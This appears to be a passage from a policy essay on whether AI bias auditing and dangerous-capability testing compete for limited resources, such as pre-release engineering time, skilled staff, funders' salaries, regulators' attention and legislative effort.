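Teams working on the dangers of advanced AI have been cut too. In May 2024 OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, less than a year after creating it to work out how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured when the team was created. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned and said that safety had taken second place to products.

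Since 2025 political pressure has given companies another reason to cut fairness work in particular. AP reported that the House Judiciary Committee had subpoenaed Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and ten other technology companies over past efforts to "advance equity" in AI. A company lawyer might therefore advise against starting a large bias programme, whatever the company spends on testing for biological-weapons risks. Some developers' system cards have devoted less space to bias over time. Political pressure, commercial pressure and competition from dangerous-capability testing could all have contributed, so the decline doesn't show which mattered most.

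### Where competition is most likely

Competition is more plausible over limited resources that both kinds of test share, such as the last days before a model's release. Most of the testing can happen in parallel, because many people can query copies of the same model at once, and a bias test that runs overnight takes no time from a team working on a practice network. The developer's engineers are harder to share, because every team needs them to set up accounts, switch off filters and answer questions.

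The capacity to fix problems is even more limited. Suppose tests finish a week before release and reveal both a racial gap in hiring decisions and a way around the filter on questions about pathogens. Engineers may have time to fix only one, since any change to the model can affect its other results and requires running tests again. The edit that Karvonen and Marks used against bias, for instance, also lowered scores on a general knowledge test. Most companies would fix the filter first, which would be justified if the model could really help someone build a weapon. But the two problems would then be in direct competition, because the bias would reach customers as a result of the decision to fix the filter.

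The two fields also compete for people who can build and run tests on large models. A good machine-learning engineer could work for either side, although specialists such as virologists and employment lawyers don't compete for the same jobs. Coefficient Giving says that staff time, not money, is the main limit on its own work, and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. It encourages the organisations it funds to raise salaries to compete for talent. Manifund lists software engineering jobs at the company behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund at $250,000 to $350,000 a year. One of Humanity AI's $500,000 grants would pay for between one and two such engineers for a year, so a bias-audit group that has to match those salaries will hire fewer people.

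Some funders also pay people to change fields. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work, offers up to $200,000 to those who switch to AI safety or biosecurity full-time. Bias auditing may lose a good deal if the recruits come from fairness research, but it loses little if they come mainly from banks and software companies. BlueDot could show which is the case by asking applicants what they did before and publishing the totals.

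Bias audits and dangerous-capability evaluations can also compete for a regulator's staff, but only if one office handles both. The EU's AI Office will handle both for certain products, but not until the delayed rules on hiring tools start in December 2027. Britain's AI Security Institute handles only dangerous capabilities, since a minister removed bias from its remit. New York's Department of Financial Services will handle both from January 2027. Its timesheets would be better evidence on whether the two compete than any survey of public opinion, because they could show whether reviews of insurers' bias tests slow down whenever a frontier developer reports an incident.

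Legislators also have limited time and limited willingness to fight with industry. Evidence that a frontier bill displaced a bias bill could include a cancelled hearing, a sponsor who switched bills, or a lobbyist's account of what each side gave up. One bill passing while the other failed would not be enough. The most suspicious case so far is the EU's Code of Practice, which developers could refuse to sign. Large-scale discrimination was dropped from its compulsory list of risks during drafting, but the drafts don't show whether negotiators gave it up to keep the four risks that remained.
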